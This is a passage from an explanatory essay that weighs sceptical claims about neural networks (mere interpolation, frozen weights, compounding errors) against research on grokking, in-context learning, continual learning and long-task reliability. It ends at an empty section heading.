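Regularisation, meaning measures against overfitting such as penalising large weights, does not explain why the networks generalise either. Without weight penalties and random cropping, the small Inception network's accuracy on new images fell by about three percentage points. On ImageNet, removing all such measures lowered accuracy by 18 points, but the network still classified 59.8 per cent of new images correctly, where guessing would get 0.1 per cent right. The theorems remain true, but they guarantee good performance on new data only when capacity is low, and they do not imply that a flexible network must fail.

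Textbooks had also taught that as a model grows, its error on new data falls and then rises as it starts fitting noise. Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2018) found in *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off* that the error can fall a second time if the model keeps growing after it is big enough to fit the training data exactly. They named this pattern double descent. (Confusingly, statisticians also call an exact fit "interpolation".) A larger model has more ways to fit the same data, and training may favour smoother ones. Zhang and colleagues showed that in linear models, gradient descent picks the exact fit with the smallest weights. But when they preprocessed images of handwritten digits, the error fell from 1.2 to 0.6 per cent while the size of the weights rose from 220 to 390, so small weights can't fully explain low error on new data.

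Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, thinks the surprise was overdone. Simple polynomials with a penalty on their higher powers can also fit pure noise and still generalise on structured data, and a decades-old kind of bound covers such cases. Leaving out a small coding term, it reads

true error ≤ training error + √((C ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n)

Here C is the length in bits of a compressed description of the trained model, n is the number of examples and δ is the accepted chance that the bound fails. With 50,000 examples and δ = 0.05, a network that compresses to 8,000 bits has an error on new cases at most 24 percentage points above its training error. A network that has learned 50,000 random labels cannot be compressed below about 166,000 bits, which gives a bound of more than 100 points and so guarantees nothing. The bound can therefore distinguish the two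 outcomes, which the older theory could not.

It doesn't explain why training on real data finds compressible networks. Sterkenburg and colleagues add that the length of a description depends on the encoding, and that calling the favoured solutions "simple" doesn't explain why they should be right about new cases. Both sides of this dispute take for granted that networks generalise, and disagree about why.

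### A network that stopped memorising

Nobody can write down the rule that a network should learn from photographs, but this is easier for arithmetic. In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained small networks on tables of modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock (with a modulus of 12, 9 + 5 is 2). Each network received part of a table, with every number represented by an arbitrary symbol, and had to fill in the rest.

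In the best-known run by Power and colleagues, a network learned division modulo 97 from half of the table. It got nearly all the training examples right within 1,000 steps. Its accuracy on the other half stayed near chance until about 100,000 steps, and approached 100 per cent only after close to a million. The researchers called this late jump "grokking". If the run had stopped at 50,000 steps, the network would only have memorised the training examples. With one of the more complicated operations, x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, the network never got past memorising, even when it was trained on 95 per cent of the table.

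Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out what a network of this kind had learned. Theirs added numbers modulo 113 and trained on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs. It places each number on a circle, as an angle w × a, where w = 2πk/113 and k is a whole number that sets how fast the angle turns. To add two numbers, it adds their angles, using identities from school trigonometry:

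cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

It then gives every candidate answer c a score:

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b)) sin(wc)

A cosine reaches its maximum of 1 at a whole number of turns, which happens here only when c is the right answer. For example, 70 + 60 = 130, which is 17 modulo 113. For c = 17, the angle is w × 113, a whole number of turns, so the score is 1. For c = 18 and k = 1, the score is 0.998, almost as high as for the right answer. The network separates the two more widely by combining five values of k: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five count equally, the right answer scores 5, and 18 scores 0.71 − 0.37 − 0.65 − 0.69 − 0.97 = −1.97. The real network gives the five somewhat different strengths.

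Nanda and colleagues checked this account by examining the network and then removing parts of its calculation. The weights that turn the network's last hidden layer into scores consist almost entirely of ten patterns, a sine and a cosine for each of the five frequencies. Sines and cosines of w(a + b) explained 93 to 98 per cent of the variation in the signals feeding those patterns. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the output raised the loss sharply, while removing everything except those five lowered it by 70 per cent. Erasing the ten patterns from the hidden layer's activity raised the loss to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 from spreading the probability evenly over all 113 answers.

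Because they knew the mechanism, they could also track how it developed during training. The network memorised the training sums during the first 1,400 passes through the data. From then until pass 9,400, its accuracy on new sums stayed low, but deleting the five frequencies harmed its performance on the training sums more and more, because it was already shifting from recall to calculation on sums it had memorised. In the last phase, a penalty on large weights removed the memorised answers, because the trigonometric method produces the same answers with smaller weights, and accuracy on new sums jumped. These networks generalised only with that penalty or some other regularisation, although Power and colleagues' division run had no weight penalty.

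Networks do not always learn this method. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) recounts that other researchers named it the "Clock" and discovered an alternative, the "Pizza". Training settings can affect which circuit a network learns, according to *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025). A good statistical fit alone doesn't identify the method, because in *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) the Clock's formulas explained 81 per cent of the variation in artificial Pizza outputs. But both methods compute sums that the network never saw in training. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025) reports finding the Clock beyond toy networks, in three mid-sized language models trained on general text.

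### What "interpolation" means

Someone might reply that a network placing numbers on a circle is still interpolating, only between points on the circle. Whether this is right depends on the definition. Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, use a common geometric one, under which a new case counts as interpolation if it lies in the convex hull of the training data. The convex hull of the points x₁ to x_N contains all their weighted averages:

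λ₁x₁ + … + λ_N x_N, where no λ is negative and all of them add up to 1

For points on a line, the hull is the segment from the lowest to the highest. For points on a sheet of paper, it is the area inside a rubber band stretched around them.

A CIFAR-10 photograph has 3,072 colour values, so it is a point in 3,072 dimensions. A new photograph lies inside the hull only if it doesn't stick out beyond the training photographs in any direction, where every weighted combination of colour values counts as a direction. High-dimensional spaces have so many directions that a new point nearly always sticks out in at least one. For points spread evenly through a ball, a 1988 theorem shows that when the dimension d is large, about 2^(d/2)/d examples are needed before a new point is likely to lie inside their hull. That is 11 trillion examples for 100 dimensions and a 459-digit number for 3,072.

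Because photographs are not spread evenly and a network does not compare raw pixels, Balestriero and colleagues repeated the test on the 512 numbers that a trained network computes for each image. When they used 10 of those numbers, 92 per cent of new CIFAR-10 images lay inside the hull. The share fell to 21 per cent with 20 numbers and to zero with 30. By this definition, image classifiers extrapolate almost all the time, and many do it well.

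Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, answers that this draws the hull in the wrong space. If two training points lie on an arc, a new point between them along the arc is off the straight line that joins them, so it counts as extrapolation even though it is in between. Bonnasse-Gahot compressed the last hidden layer of several small image classifiers from 128 numbers to four or eight, which was enough to keep the accuracy. In this smaller space, the vast majority of test images fell inside the hull. The classifiers were also more accurate on images close to a training example, and this effect was stronger in the better classifiers.

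This looser sense is closer to what the critics mean. François Chollet, the creator of the Keras programming library, describes "local generalisation", in which performance declines gradually as inputs get further from the training data. Marcus likewise requires test cases to be similar to the training data. The claim that networks only interpolate is therefore false of nearly every image classifier in the strict sense, though in the looser sense it fits the ones that Bonnasse-Gahot tested.

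The looser sense doesn't imply a fixed limit, however, because the network learns the space in which distance is measured. The addition network maps 3 + 4 and 2 + 5 to the same point on the circle, although they have no numbers in common. To show that a network cannot handle some new kind of problem, a critic has to show either that the problem is far from the training data in this learned space or that the network fails on it. Marcus's reading test was evidence of such failure in the models of 2017.

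### Copied text and leaked test questions

Language models sometimes reproduce passages of their training text word for word, and Lin recommends that developers check for this in sensitive areas. The academic publisher SAGE and the Association for Psychological Science warn authors that a model may have reproduced substantial text from other sources. Lin objects to treating all output as copied. Lin considers it more common for a model to paraphrase a source without credit or borrow the structure of its argument, which a search for matching text would miss.

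Memorisation also complicates testing, because a model may score highly by recalling questions that were in its training text. This problem is called contamination. Keller and Eisenmann describe a dispute over whether GPT-4 could keep track of what other people believe. It reached human level on standard psychological tests of false belief, but critics pointed out that those tests had probably been in its training data. One group then wrote new tests from scratch, and GPT-4 scored about ten percentage points below people on every task. For another study, an assistant who did not know the hypothesis wrote forty new false-belief problems, and GPT-4 solved about as many as six-year-old children do. In a third, large models passed a well-known test about what one character thinks another believes, but sometimes failed when researchers reworded it.

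The standard tests probably overstated GPT-4's ability, but it still showed much of that ability on questions it could not have seen. Because test questions in the training data can inflate a score by an unknown amount, results on new questions are better evidence than any general argument about what networks do.

### Problems newer than the training data

The International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for high-school students, sets new problems every year, so a model trained before the contest cannot have seen their solutions. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof reached silver-medal level with proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Keller and Eisenmann report that language models performed at gold-medal level at the 2025 contest, on problems in number theory, combinatorics, algebra and geometry.

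New contest problems can still resemble old ones. Setters choose problems that known techniques can solve, and many earlier problems are online with their solutions. A critic may therefore call a new proof a recombination of familiar steps, but nobody can look up the right combination in old solutions, and one false step breaks the proof. The contests are weaker evidence about subjects with fewer worked examples and no reliable way to check an answer.

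## The claim that a trained model cannot learn anything new

A model's weights normally stay fixed after release, so a model that solves an unfamiliar problem today may be no better at a similar one tomorrow. Many people conclude that it cannot learn. *Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots* describes a similar view, the "frozen" version of the parrot claim, which holds that a system with fixed weights can only imitate revising its beliefs.

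The statement about weights is correct, but to conclude that the model cannot learn, we must also assume that learning happens only in the weights. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* defines learning as updating weights. By that definition, the claim is true of nearly every released model, but we cannot infer from it what a model can do after reading the manual for an unfamiliar machine.

### Weights, context and external memory

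Suppose a user tells a chat assistant that she is a vegetarian. The effect depends on where the product holds the information.

| Place | What happens to the remark | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Nothing, unless the company later trains a model on its chat logs | Until the next training run |
| Context | The model reads it with every reply and can suggest suitable recipes | Until the conversation ends or outgrows the context window |
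| External memory | The product may save a note and copy it into later conversations | Until someone deletes the note |

According to Lin, some people mistakenly think of a chatbot as a diary that learns from everything they type, while others make the opposite mistake of thinking it produces each reply in isolation. Lin recommends asking where a particular product stores information and how the product reuses it. *Transformer* compares an assistant with saved notes to the hero of the film *Memento*, who tattoos clues on his body because he cannot form new memories.

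### Learning a task from the prompt

The best-known evidence that a model can pick up a task without any change to its weights comes from GPT-3, OpenAI's model with 175 billion weights. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) distorted 10,000 common English words in five ways and had the model recover the originals. The prompt contained an instruction and zero, one or 100 solved examples.

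| Task | Example | No examples | One example | 100 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove inserted symbols | s.u!c/c!e.s s i/o/n → succession | 8.3% | 45.4% | 67.2% |
| Unscramble all but the first two and last two letters | opoepnnt → opponent | 8.9% | 25.9% | 39.7% |
| Rotate the letters back | lyinevitab → inevitably | 3.7% | 21.7% | 37.9% |
| Unscramble all but the first and last letters | criroptuon → corruption | 2.3% | 8.6% | 15.1% |
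| Reverse the letters | stcejbo → objects | 0.1% | 0.5% | 0.4% |

The weights were the same throughout, so the improvement came from the examples. Smaller models gained less from them. Even 100 examples did not help GPT-3 reverse a word (last row).

Brown and colleagues did not settle whether a model learns a new task from its prompt or recognises one from its training data. They thought the model learned to solve word puzzles from the prompt, because such puzzles are unlikely to appear in ordinary text, but they could not rule out that some did appear there. A single example may also have helped mostly by clarifying the instruction. Recognition is a less likely explanation for later models' performance on the invented languages that Zimmerman and colleagues described to them, because those languages did not exist before the experiment.

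### Induction heads

Researchers have worked out how networks do the simplest kind of in-context learning, which is continuing a pattern that occurred earlier in the text. It depends on attention heads, the parts of a language model that bring information from earlier tokens into the calculation at the current one. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, use the example "The cat sat on the mat. The cat". Two heads in different layers work together to continue it:

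1. At every token, a head in an earlier layer copies in information about the token just before. The vector for "sat" now also records that "cat" came before it.
2. At the second "cat", a head in a later layer finds earlier tokens that came after "cat". It finds "sat".
3. This later head, called the induction head, raises the score of "sat" as the next token.

After the program adds "sat" to the text, the same steps lead to "on", then to each remaining word in the sentence. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) explains that this takes two layers because "sat" and the second "cat" have no information in common before the first step, so no head could match them.

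The procedure works for any pair of tokens, including pairs that never occurred together in training. Olsson and colleagues define induction heads by their behaviour on random tokens, where knowledge of English doesn't help. The weights contain a general rule for using the context, so the model can use information that appears only there.

Olsson and colleagues studied 34 models throughout training. They measured in-context learning by how much better a model predicted the 500th token of a text than the 50th. Most of this ability appeared in a short period early in training, at the same time as the induction heads. When they changed the network's design so that the heads formed at a different time, the improvement also came at that time. Removing the heads from small models greatly reduced in-context learning. For large models the evidence was only correlational, and they hypothesized that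 induction heads account for most in-context learning there too.

Later work contradicts that hypothesis for tasks like GPT-3's word puzzles. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) compares induction heads with function-vector heads, whose activity encodes the task as a whole, such as "give the opposite". To find the function-vector heads, Yin and Steinhardt shuffled the answers in a prompt so that its examples no longer showed a consistent task. They then replaced one head's activity with its average from intact prompts. If this made the correct answer more likely, that head carried information about the task.

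Yin and Steinhardt then disabled heads in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion weights. Disabling function-vector heads seriously damaged performance on tasks with ten examples. In models with more than a billion weights, disabling induction heads did about as much harm as disabling random heads, as long as the strongest function-vector heads stayed intact. Many function-vector heads started as induction heads earlier in training, and none changed the other way. Yin and Steinhardt suggest that copying patterns may help a network develop the more abstract mechanism.

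### A network that learns which machine pays

Reinforcement learning can also produce a network that learns while its weights stay fixed. *RL²* (Duan, Schulman and Chen, 2016) trained recurrent networks, which carry activations forward from one step to the next, on many different tasks. Ordinary reinforcement learning slowly adjusts the weights until they encode a fast learning procedure. The activations store what the network has learned about the current task. On new tasks, the networks did nearly as well as algorithms that people had designed and proved optimal. Wang, Botvinick and colleagues published the same idea the same month in *Learning to reinforcement learn* (2016).

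The two-armed bandit is a simple case. A player has a fixed number of pulls on two slot machines and does not know how often either one pays. Suppose that every episode brings two new machines, and that each machine's chance of paying can be anything between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely. If a machine has paid w times in n pulls, its expected chance of paying next time is (w + 1)/(n + 2). One episode might begin like this:

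| Pull | Choice | Result | Estimate for left machine | Estimate for right machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the first | – | – | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 1 | Left | Nothing | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| 2 | Right | Pays | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| 3 | Right | Pays | 1/3 | 3/4 |
| 4 | Right | Nothing | 1/3 | 3/5 |

Averaged over many episodes, a player who always picks the machine with the higher estimate wins 50 per cent of the time on the first pull, 58 per cent on the second and 61 per cent on the fourth. Someone who knew in advance which machine was better would win 67 per cent of the time.

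A recurrent network can play in the same way. In *What is Going on Inside Recurrent Meta Reinforcement Learning Agents?* (2021), the network has only 48 recurrent units and receives its own last action and the resulting reward as input at each step. A fixed preference for the left machine would win half the time, because the machines change with every episode. Any rule that makes good use of earlier results wins more often, so training moves the weights towards such a rule. The network need not store the fractions in the table, but its activations have to hold something that does the same job. *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents* (2020) trained networks for 100 million steps on bandits with 20 pulls per episode. As its title indicates, they came to act like a player who makes the best possible use of the evidence. (Such a player sometimes tries the less familiar machine even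 when its estimate is lower.)

Even with its weights fixed after training, the network's choices still improve within each episode. But when its activations reset for a new episode, it loses what it learned in the previous one.

### A worker who never gets past the first day

Dwarkesh Patel, host of the Dwarkesh Podcast, made a stronger objection in June 2025. Patel accepts that models learn within a session but objects that they don't retain what they learn. After spending more than a hundred hours trying to use language models to edit transcripts, choose clips and write essays, Patel rated them five out of ten. When Patel wrote an essay with a model, its suggestions became good after about four paragraphs of corrections, but it had lost all of this by the next session, whereas a human editor would have kept improving for months.

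Patel compares this to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away after the first mistake and giving the next one written notes on what went wrong. No student would learn to play, however good the notes became. Patel adds in the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* that jobs are full of small skills specific to one workplace, such as recognising a certain kind of cell in slides that one laboratory prepares in its own way. A developer could train a model for any one of these skills, but not for all of them in every workplace.

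In a reply on the Dwarkesh Podcast's site, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt agreed that learning on the job matters but questioned how different the human version is. Greenblatt suggested that people learn at work mostly by noticing that something went well or badly and adjusting, which resembles reinforcement learning. On this view, models are worse at judging their own work and need many more examples, but these are differences of degree and are shrinking. Greenblatt also thought that some ordinary extra training would probably solve Patel's editing problems, and that models failed at most useful tasks for other reasons.

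Patel's evidence came from one person's work with the models of early 2025, so we can infer little from it about how well later models perform when they start a job. Patel did identify something that in-context learning alone does not provide. He estimated a 50% chance that by 2032 AI would learn any white-collar job as easily as a person does.

### Longer contexts and written notes

One solution would be to never end the session. If new employees take six months to become useful, a model might keep six months of work in its context. *Transformer* reports that several companies now offer context windows of one to two million tokens, and that two million tokens is about 25 novels.

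Memory is an obstacle to using long contexts. A model stores intermediate results for each token it has read so that it doesn't have to reprocess the whole text for every new token. These results take up 320 kilobytes per token in Meta's Llama 3 70B, according to Dwarkesh Podcast's *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*. An hour of video is about a million tokens, which would need 320 gigabytes at that rate, more than twice the 140 gigabytes that the model's weights occupy. Developers have ways to compress these results or to read only some of them. Models also tend to perform worse in very long contexts, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has suggested that training on shorter ones may be a cause.

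Written summaries take much less space but leave things out. Patel found that Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, often undid improvements they had worked out together because its summary of the session omitted the reasons for them. Patel expects summaries to work better in programming, where most of what matters is already text, than in jobs that depend on skills that are hard to put into words.

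### Changing the weights during use

Training a model on new material can damage what it already knows, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. A network with two weights shows why. Its output is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and both weights equal 1, so it correctly gives 2 for the input (1, 1). If it is then trained to give 3 for the input (1, 0), gradient descent raises w₁ to 3 and leaves w₂ alone, because only w₁ affects that answer. The network has learned the new case, but it now gives 4 for the old one. Training on both examples together would find the weights 3 and −1, which get both right.

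IBM's *AI inches toward a more human kind of memory* divides the remedies into three groups. Replay mixes old examples with the new ones, as in the toy network. Regularisation limits changes to weights that matter for earlier tasks. The third group adds capacity for new skills. Low-rank adaptation, a popular example, freezes the original weights and trains a small set of extra ones. Transformer reports that this works for small adjustments but not for large changes in skill.

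Google's Titans design adds a small memory module that updates its own weights during use whenever the input is surprising, while the main model stays frozen. Its successor, Hope, has parts that change at different speeds. IBM reports that Hope beat a standard transformer, the usual design for language models, on tests of language modelling and common-sense reasoning. Gabe Goodhart, an AI architect at IBM, thinks the approach may reduce interference with earlier learning but has not solved forgetting. Goodhart also sees value in fixed weights because users and companies rely on a system working the same way from day to day.

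At least one widely used product does learn from its users. Cursor Tab, which suggests edits to programmers, updates its weights based on which suggestions they accept. It handles more than 400 million requests a day, all of which train it on the same task. Patel points out that no single user or company produces nearly enough data for this method. A model can learn from a few examples in its context, but it needs far more examples to learn by updating its weights.

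Self-distillation tries to combine the two. After a long session, a developer trains the model to make the same predictions without the session's text as it made with the text in context. This needs no automatic check of the answers and gives a training signal at every token. Patel considers it promising and can imagine that by the end of 2027, models will work with someone for a week and then store what they learned in their weights.

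A model can also edit its weights directly. *An AI Model Just Rewrote Its Own Weights* (Faisal, 2026) reports an experiment by Jiajun Fan's team in which an open model with 27 billion weights examined its own failures on mathematics problems. The model found a direction in its activations that separated finished answers from those that ran out of tokens, and it weakened that direction in its weights. Its accuracy on 490 new problems rose by 6.6 percentage points, or about 32 problems. Correcting a recurring fault like this is easier than absorbing months of experience in a particular job.

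Fixed weights therefore do not prevent a model from learning, and products like Cursor Tab show that the weights need not stay fixed. The unsolved engineering problem is making a model keep what it learns from one workplace's limited data, month after month, without losing other skills. Amodei said in August 2025 that this might be less difficult than it seems, and Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, predicted a satisfying solution in 2026. Patel expects gradual progress, as with in-context learning, which worked in GPT-3 and has been improving since.

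## The claim that errors must multiply over long outputs

Language models are autoregressive, meaning each token they write becomes part of the input for the next, so a mistake can affect everything that follows. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, argued in slides for a 2023 debate at New York University that such models are "doomed" because a long enough answer is almost certain to go wrong somewhere.

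### LeCun's formula

Let e be the probability that any given token takes the answer outside the set of correct answers. The answer survives that token with probability 1 − e. If errors are independent, it survives two tokens with probability (1 − e)², and n tokens with probability

P(correct) = (1 − e)ⁿ

With e = 0.01, a 100-token answer is right 37 per cent of the time. For 1,000 tokens, or about 750 words, the probability is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.00004, about one in 23,000. Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, expresses the decline as a half-life of roughly ln 2 / e tokens, which is about 70 tokens at an error rate of 1 per cent and 700 at 0.1 per cent.

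In a 2024 interview, LeCun acknowledged that the independence of errors is a strong assumption, as Sawtell-Rickson (2025) recounts in *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?*. LeCun's slides for a September 2025 seminar included the formula again, with the note "assuming independence of errors". According to the trade publication PPC Land, LeCun still considered the problem "not fixable (without a major redesign)" and recommended an architecture that predicts abstract representations of the world instead of tokens.

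The essay *Contra LeCun on "Autoregressive LLMs are doomed"* quotes a fuller version of the argument from one of LeCun's defenders. A model learns from text that people wrote, but when generating a long output it also reads its own text. Suppose ChatGPT is analysing a chess game and writes that the queen was captured when it is still on the board. Chess books don't contain that kind of mistake, so the model has had little training in how to continue from it. It carries on as if the queen were gone, and its text drifts further from anything in the training data. To learn to recover, it would need a vast number of examples of its own mistakes followed by corrections, and the defender doubted that anyone could collect them.

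Pretraining text does lack such examples, but reinforcement learning can supply them because the model trains on its own outputs, including its mistakes. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) traces this remedy to a 2015 proposal.

### What the formula assumes

The formula applies as much to a typist who gets one character in a hundred wrong as it does to a neural network, yet typists produce correct pages because they go back and fix their mistakes. To infer a limit on language models from the formula, we have to assume that every token is equally likely to be wrong, that errors are independent, and that errors are never corrected.

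Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, reject the assumption of equal risk. They cite a study that measured how much better a model predicts each token when it can read distant context as well as the nearby words. Only about 9 per cent of tokens in natural text benefited much. Arbuzov and colleagues call these the key tokens, and argue that grammar and the surrounding words make the others nearly certain. If k of the n tokens are key, the formula becomes

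P(correct) ≈ (1 − e_key)ᵏ × (1 − e_non)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

Unequal error rates alone don't make a long answer more likely to be correct. If half of the tokens have an error rate of 2 per cent and the rest never go wrong, the average is still 1 per cent, and a 1,000-token answer is correct with probability 0.98⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.00004, as before. The probability would be much higher if the number of key tokens grew more slowly than the text. The table shows the probability of a correct answer when each key token has a 1 per cent risk of error and the others have none.

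| Length in tokens | Every token is key | 9% of tokens are key | Key tokens grow as √n |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 37% | 91% | 90% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 40% | 73% |
| 10,000 | practically 0 | 0.01% | 37% |
| 100,000 | practically 0 | practically 0 | 4% |

Arbuzov and colleagues expect the number of key tokens to grow slowly with output length, or even to reach a fixed maximum, because a book-length argument still depends on a limited number of critical decisions. The 9 per cent figure doesn't establish this, because if key tokens make up the same share of outputs at every length, the chance of a correct output still falls exponentially, though with a longer half-life. Arbuzov and colleagues concede that nobody has measured the number of key tokens and the two error rates together on one benchmark.

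The claim also assumes that errors are independent, but they can cluster. Suppose that 1 per cent of answers are wrong from the first token to the last and the others contain no errors. The average error rate per token is then 1 per cent, but an answer of any length is right 99 per cent of the time.

LeCun's conclusion can still hold even if errors are not independent. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (Majumdar, 2026) proves that reliability falls at least exponentially as the output gets longer if each new token has at least some fixed probability of making a so-far acceptable answer wrong and later tokens never undo an error. The paper also shows how much depends on the definition of an error. Any deviation makes the answer wrong if it must match a reference text exactly, but if paraphrases count as correct, only tokens that commit the answer to a wrong meaning do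 so. The dispute is therefore mainly about whether the risk of a serious error stays above some minimum and whether the system can correct one.

### What recovery changes

Miranda suggests comparing the formula with a model that has two states, on track and off track. At each step, a process that is on track leaves it with probability e, and one that is off track returns with probability r. In the long run, departures and returns must balance. If T is the share of time on track, then

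T × e = (1 − T) × r, so T = r / (e + r)

For e = 0.01 and r = 0.2, this gives 0.2 / 0.21, or about 95 per cent. Over 1,000 steps, the process would leave the track nine or ten times and take five steps on average to get back. The chance of a transcript with no errors is still 0.00004, but the chance of being on track at the last step is 95 per cent, and would be the same after a million steps.

The difference matters most for models that write out a chain of thought, because the user needs the final answer to be correct, not every step before it. In the discussion of the chess example, the writer Gwern argued against LeCun that a model can write down a wrong estimate and later correct it, so the probability of error can fall as the text gets longer. LeCun's defender accepted this but replied that a long text sampled from a model still becomes exponentially less probable, as human writing,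 than a text that a person wrote. The essay answers that a text can be untypical in this sense and still be correct.

Some mistakes are permanent, such as deleting a file or making one that nobody notices. The formula still applies to these, with a smaller number in place of e. If one mistake in a hundred is permanent, the rate falls from 0.01 to 0.0001. A run of 1,000 steps then has a 90 per cent chance of avoiding permanent mistakes, and a run of 10,000 steps has a 37 per cent chance.

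Whether a model recovers from an error depends partly on what the system around it can check. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers on long tasks, reports that models do not reliably improve their reasoning by reviewing it without outside information. A failed software test or a rejected proof step provides such information. The survey also finds that the same model completes longer tasks when the surrounding program handles memory, tools and retries better.

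### Small gains in accuracy and long tasks

The formula also has an optimistic reading. Let p be the probability of getting one step right, and ask how many steps H a model can complete with an overall success rate of s. Under LeCun's assumptions, pᴴ = s, so

H = ln(s) / ln(p)

A model that is 99 per cent accurate per step has a 50 per cent chance of completing a 69-step task, and one that is 99.9 per cent accurate has the same chance of completing a 693-step task. A test of single steps would show an improvement of less than one percentage point, even though the tasks are ten times as long. If developers keep halving the error rate at regular intervals, the length grows exponentially, though LeCun's defender had treated the same relation as bad news because each halving "merely doubles" the length.

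Sinha and colleagues then tested whether accuracy per step is constant. They gave models a list of common five-letter words, each paired with a whole number between −99 and 99. In every turn they named one word, and the model had to look up its number and add it to a running total. The models had the plan and all the knowledge they needed, so any failure was in carrying out the plan. Nearly all the models got the first step right almost every time. Without a chain of thought, however, even the best of the Qwen and Gemma models tested, with 32 billion weights, fell below 50 per cent accuracy within 15 turns.

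Part of the reason was that the models became less accurate as they went on. To find out why, the researchers replaced a model's earlier answers with a history containing a chosen share of errors and measured its accuracy at turn 100. With a fully correct history, models of more than 200 billion weights were still almost perfect, but their accuracy fell as the share of errors rose. Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning, and making the models larger did not eliminate it. The result supports LeCun's defender on the chess game, because past errors made new ones more likely.

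Self-conditioning disappeared in Qwen3 models that reinforcement learning had trained to reason before answering. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. The training may have directed them toward correct answers rather than likely continuations. The set-up also removed their earlier reasoning from the context, which may have reduced the influence of past turns. Deleting old turns helped the other models too, but prompting them to check their own answers did not fully solve the problem.

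The researchers also measured how many additions a model could do in a single turn with at least 80 per cent accuracy. Even very large models managed no more than six when they had to answer directly. With reasoning, Gemini 2.5 Pro managed 120, Claude 4 Sonnet managed 432 and GPT-5 managed 2,176. If LeCun's formula applied, GPT-5's result would imply an error rate of about one in 10,000 steps. But adding numbers is much simpler than most work, and a model can add them in any order, so a high score here doesn't guarantee success on a task in which each step depends on the last.

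A later experiment used steps that do depend on one another. *When LLMs Stop Following Steps* (Panda, Kadasi and colleagues, 2026) gave 15 models a list of instructions such as "S₅ = S₄ / S₂", each of which used earlier results, and asked for the last value. The models had between 1.5 billion and 1.1 trillion weights and could not use tools. Average accuracy fell from 63 per cent with 5 steps to 20 per cent with 95. When instructions could refer to values from up to seven steps back, accuracy dropped by a further 24 points.

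The decline is large, but LeCun's formula predicts a much larger one. Under the formula, 63 per cent accuracy over 5 steps implies 91 per cent accuracy per step, and therefore about 0.02 per cent over 95 steps. The comparison is rough because accuracy averaged over strong and weak models falls more slowly than a typical model's accuracy. Some failures also had causes other than arithmetic slips. Longer lists led more models to skip steps, and the share of outputs with a readable answer fell by 25 percentage points.

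Panda and colleagues found almost no recovery once a model had given a wrong answer. Average accuracy rose by 0.03 percentage points when they counted an output as correct if any of its answers was right, instead of only if the first one was. This measure leaves out mistakes that a model fixed in its reasoning before giving its first answer. The study also didn't test the leading commercial models.

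### A million small steps

Another way to prevent errors from accumulating is to check each step before taking the next. In the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle from a well-known Apple study of reasoning models, a player moves a stack of discs between three pegs without ever placing a larger disc on a smaller one. Solving it with n discs takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so 20 discs require 1,048,575. In 2025 Meyerson and colleagues had language models complete a run of more than a million moves.

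*LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, 2026) describes the method. The program calls a model separately for each move and shows it only the current position, so that earlier mistakes and reasoning cannot affect it. The program discards suspicious responses and keeps asking for the same move until one answer leads every other by a set number of votes.

Suppose that a single answer is right 99 per cent of the time. Without voting, the run of 1,048,575 moves would in practice never succeed. With voting, a wrong move wins only if it gets k votes ahead of the right one. In the worst case, where all wrong answers agree, the probability of this is about (0.01 / 0.99)ᵏ. With a required lead of three votes, that is about one in a million per move, and the run succeeds about a third of the time. With a lead of four, it is about one in 100 million, and the run succeeds 99 per cent of the time.

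Voting helps only when the right answer is the most common one. If a model picks the right move 40 per cent of the time and the same wrong move 60 per cent of the time, voting until one move leads by four selects the right move in only 16 per cent of cases, and requiring a bigger lead lowers that share. Pushkin and Abbé found this problem in Checkers Jumping, a puzzle in which two blocks of n pieces swap places along a row in (n + 1)² − 1 moves. Most moves had an error rate near zero, but with 12 or more pieces a side, OpenAI's o4-mini got certain moves wrong more than half the time. Each call was given only one position, so no later step could correct the mistake.

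Their remedy is to let the model look ahead. When the votes on a move disagree, the program prompts it for the next eight moves from both the current position and the previous one, then takes a vote on what those sequences imply. This can expose a move that leads to a contradiction. With lookahead, o4-mini solved the puzzle with up to 13 pieces a side, compared with 11 when it chose each move in isolation. The 13-piece puzzle takes only 195 moves, so a few hard steps can matter far more than the length of the task. Different models also found different moves hard, which suggests that combining models might help further.

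### Whole tasks

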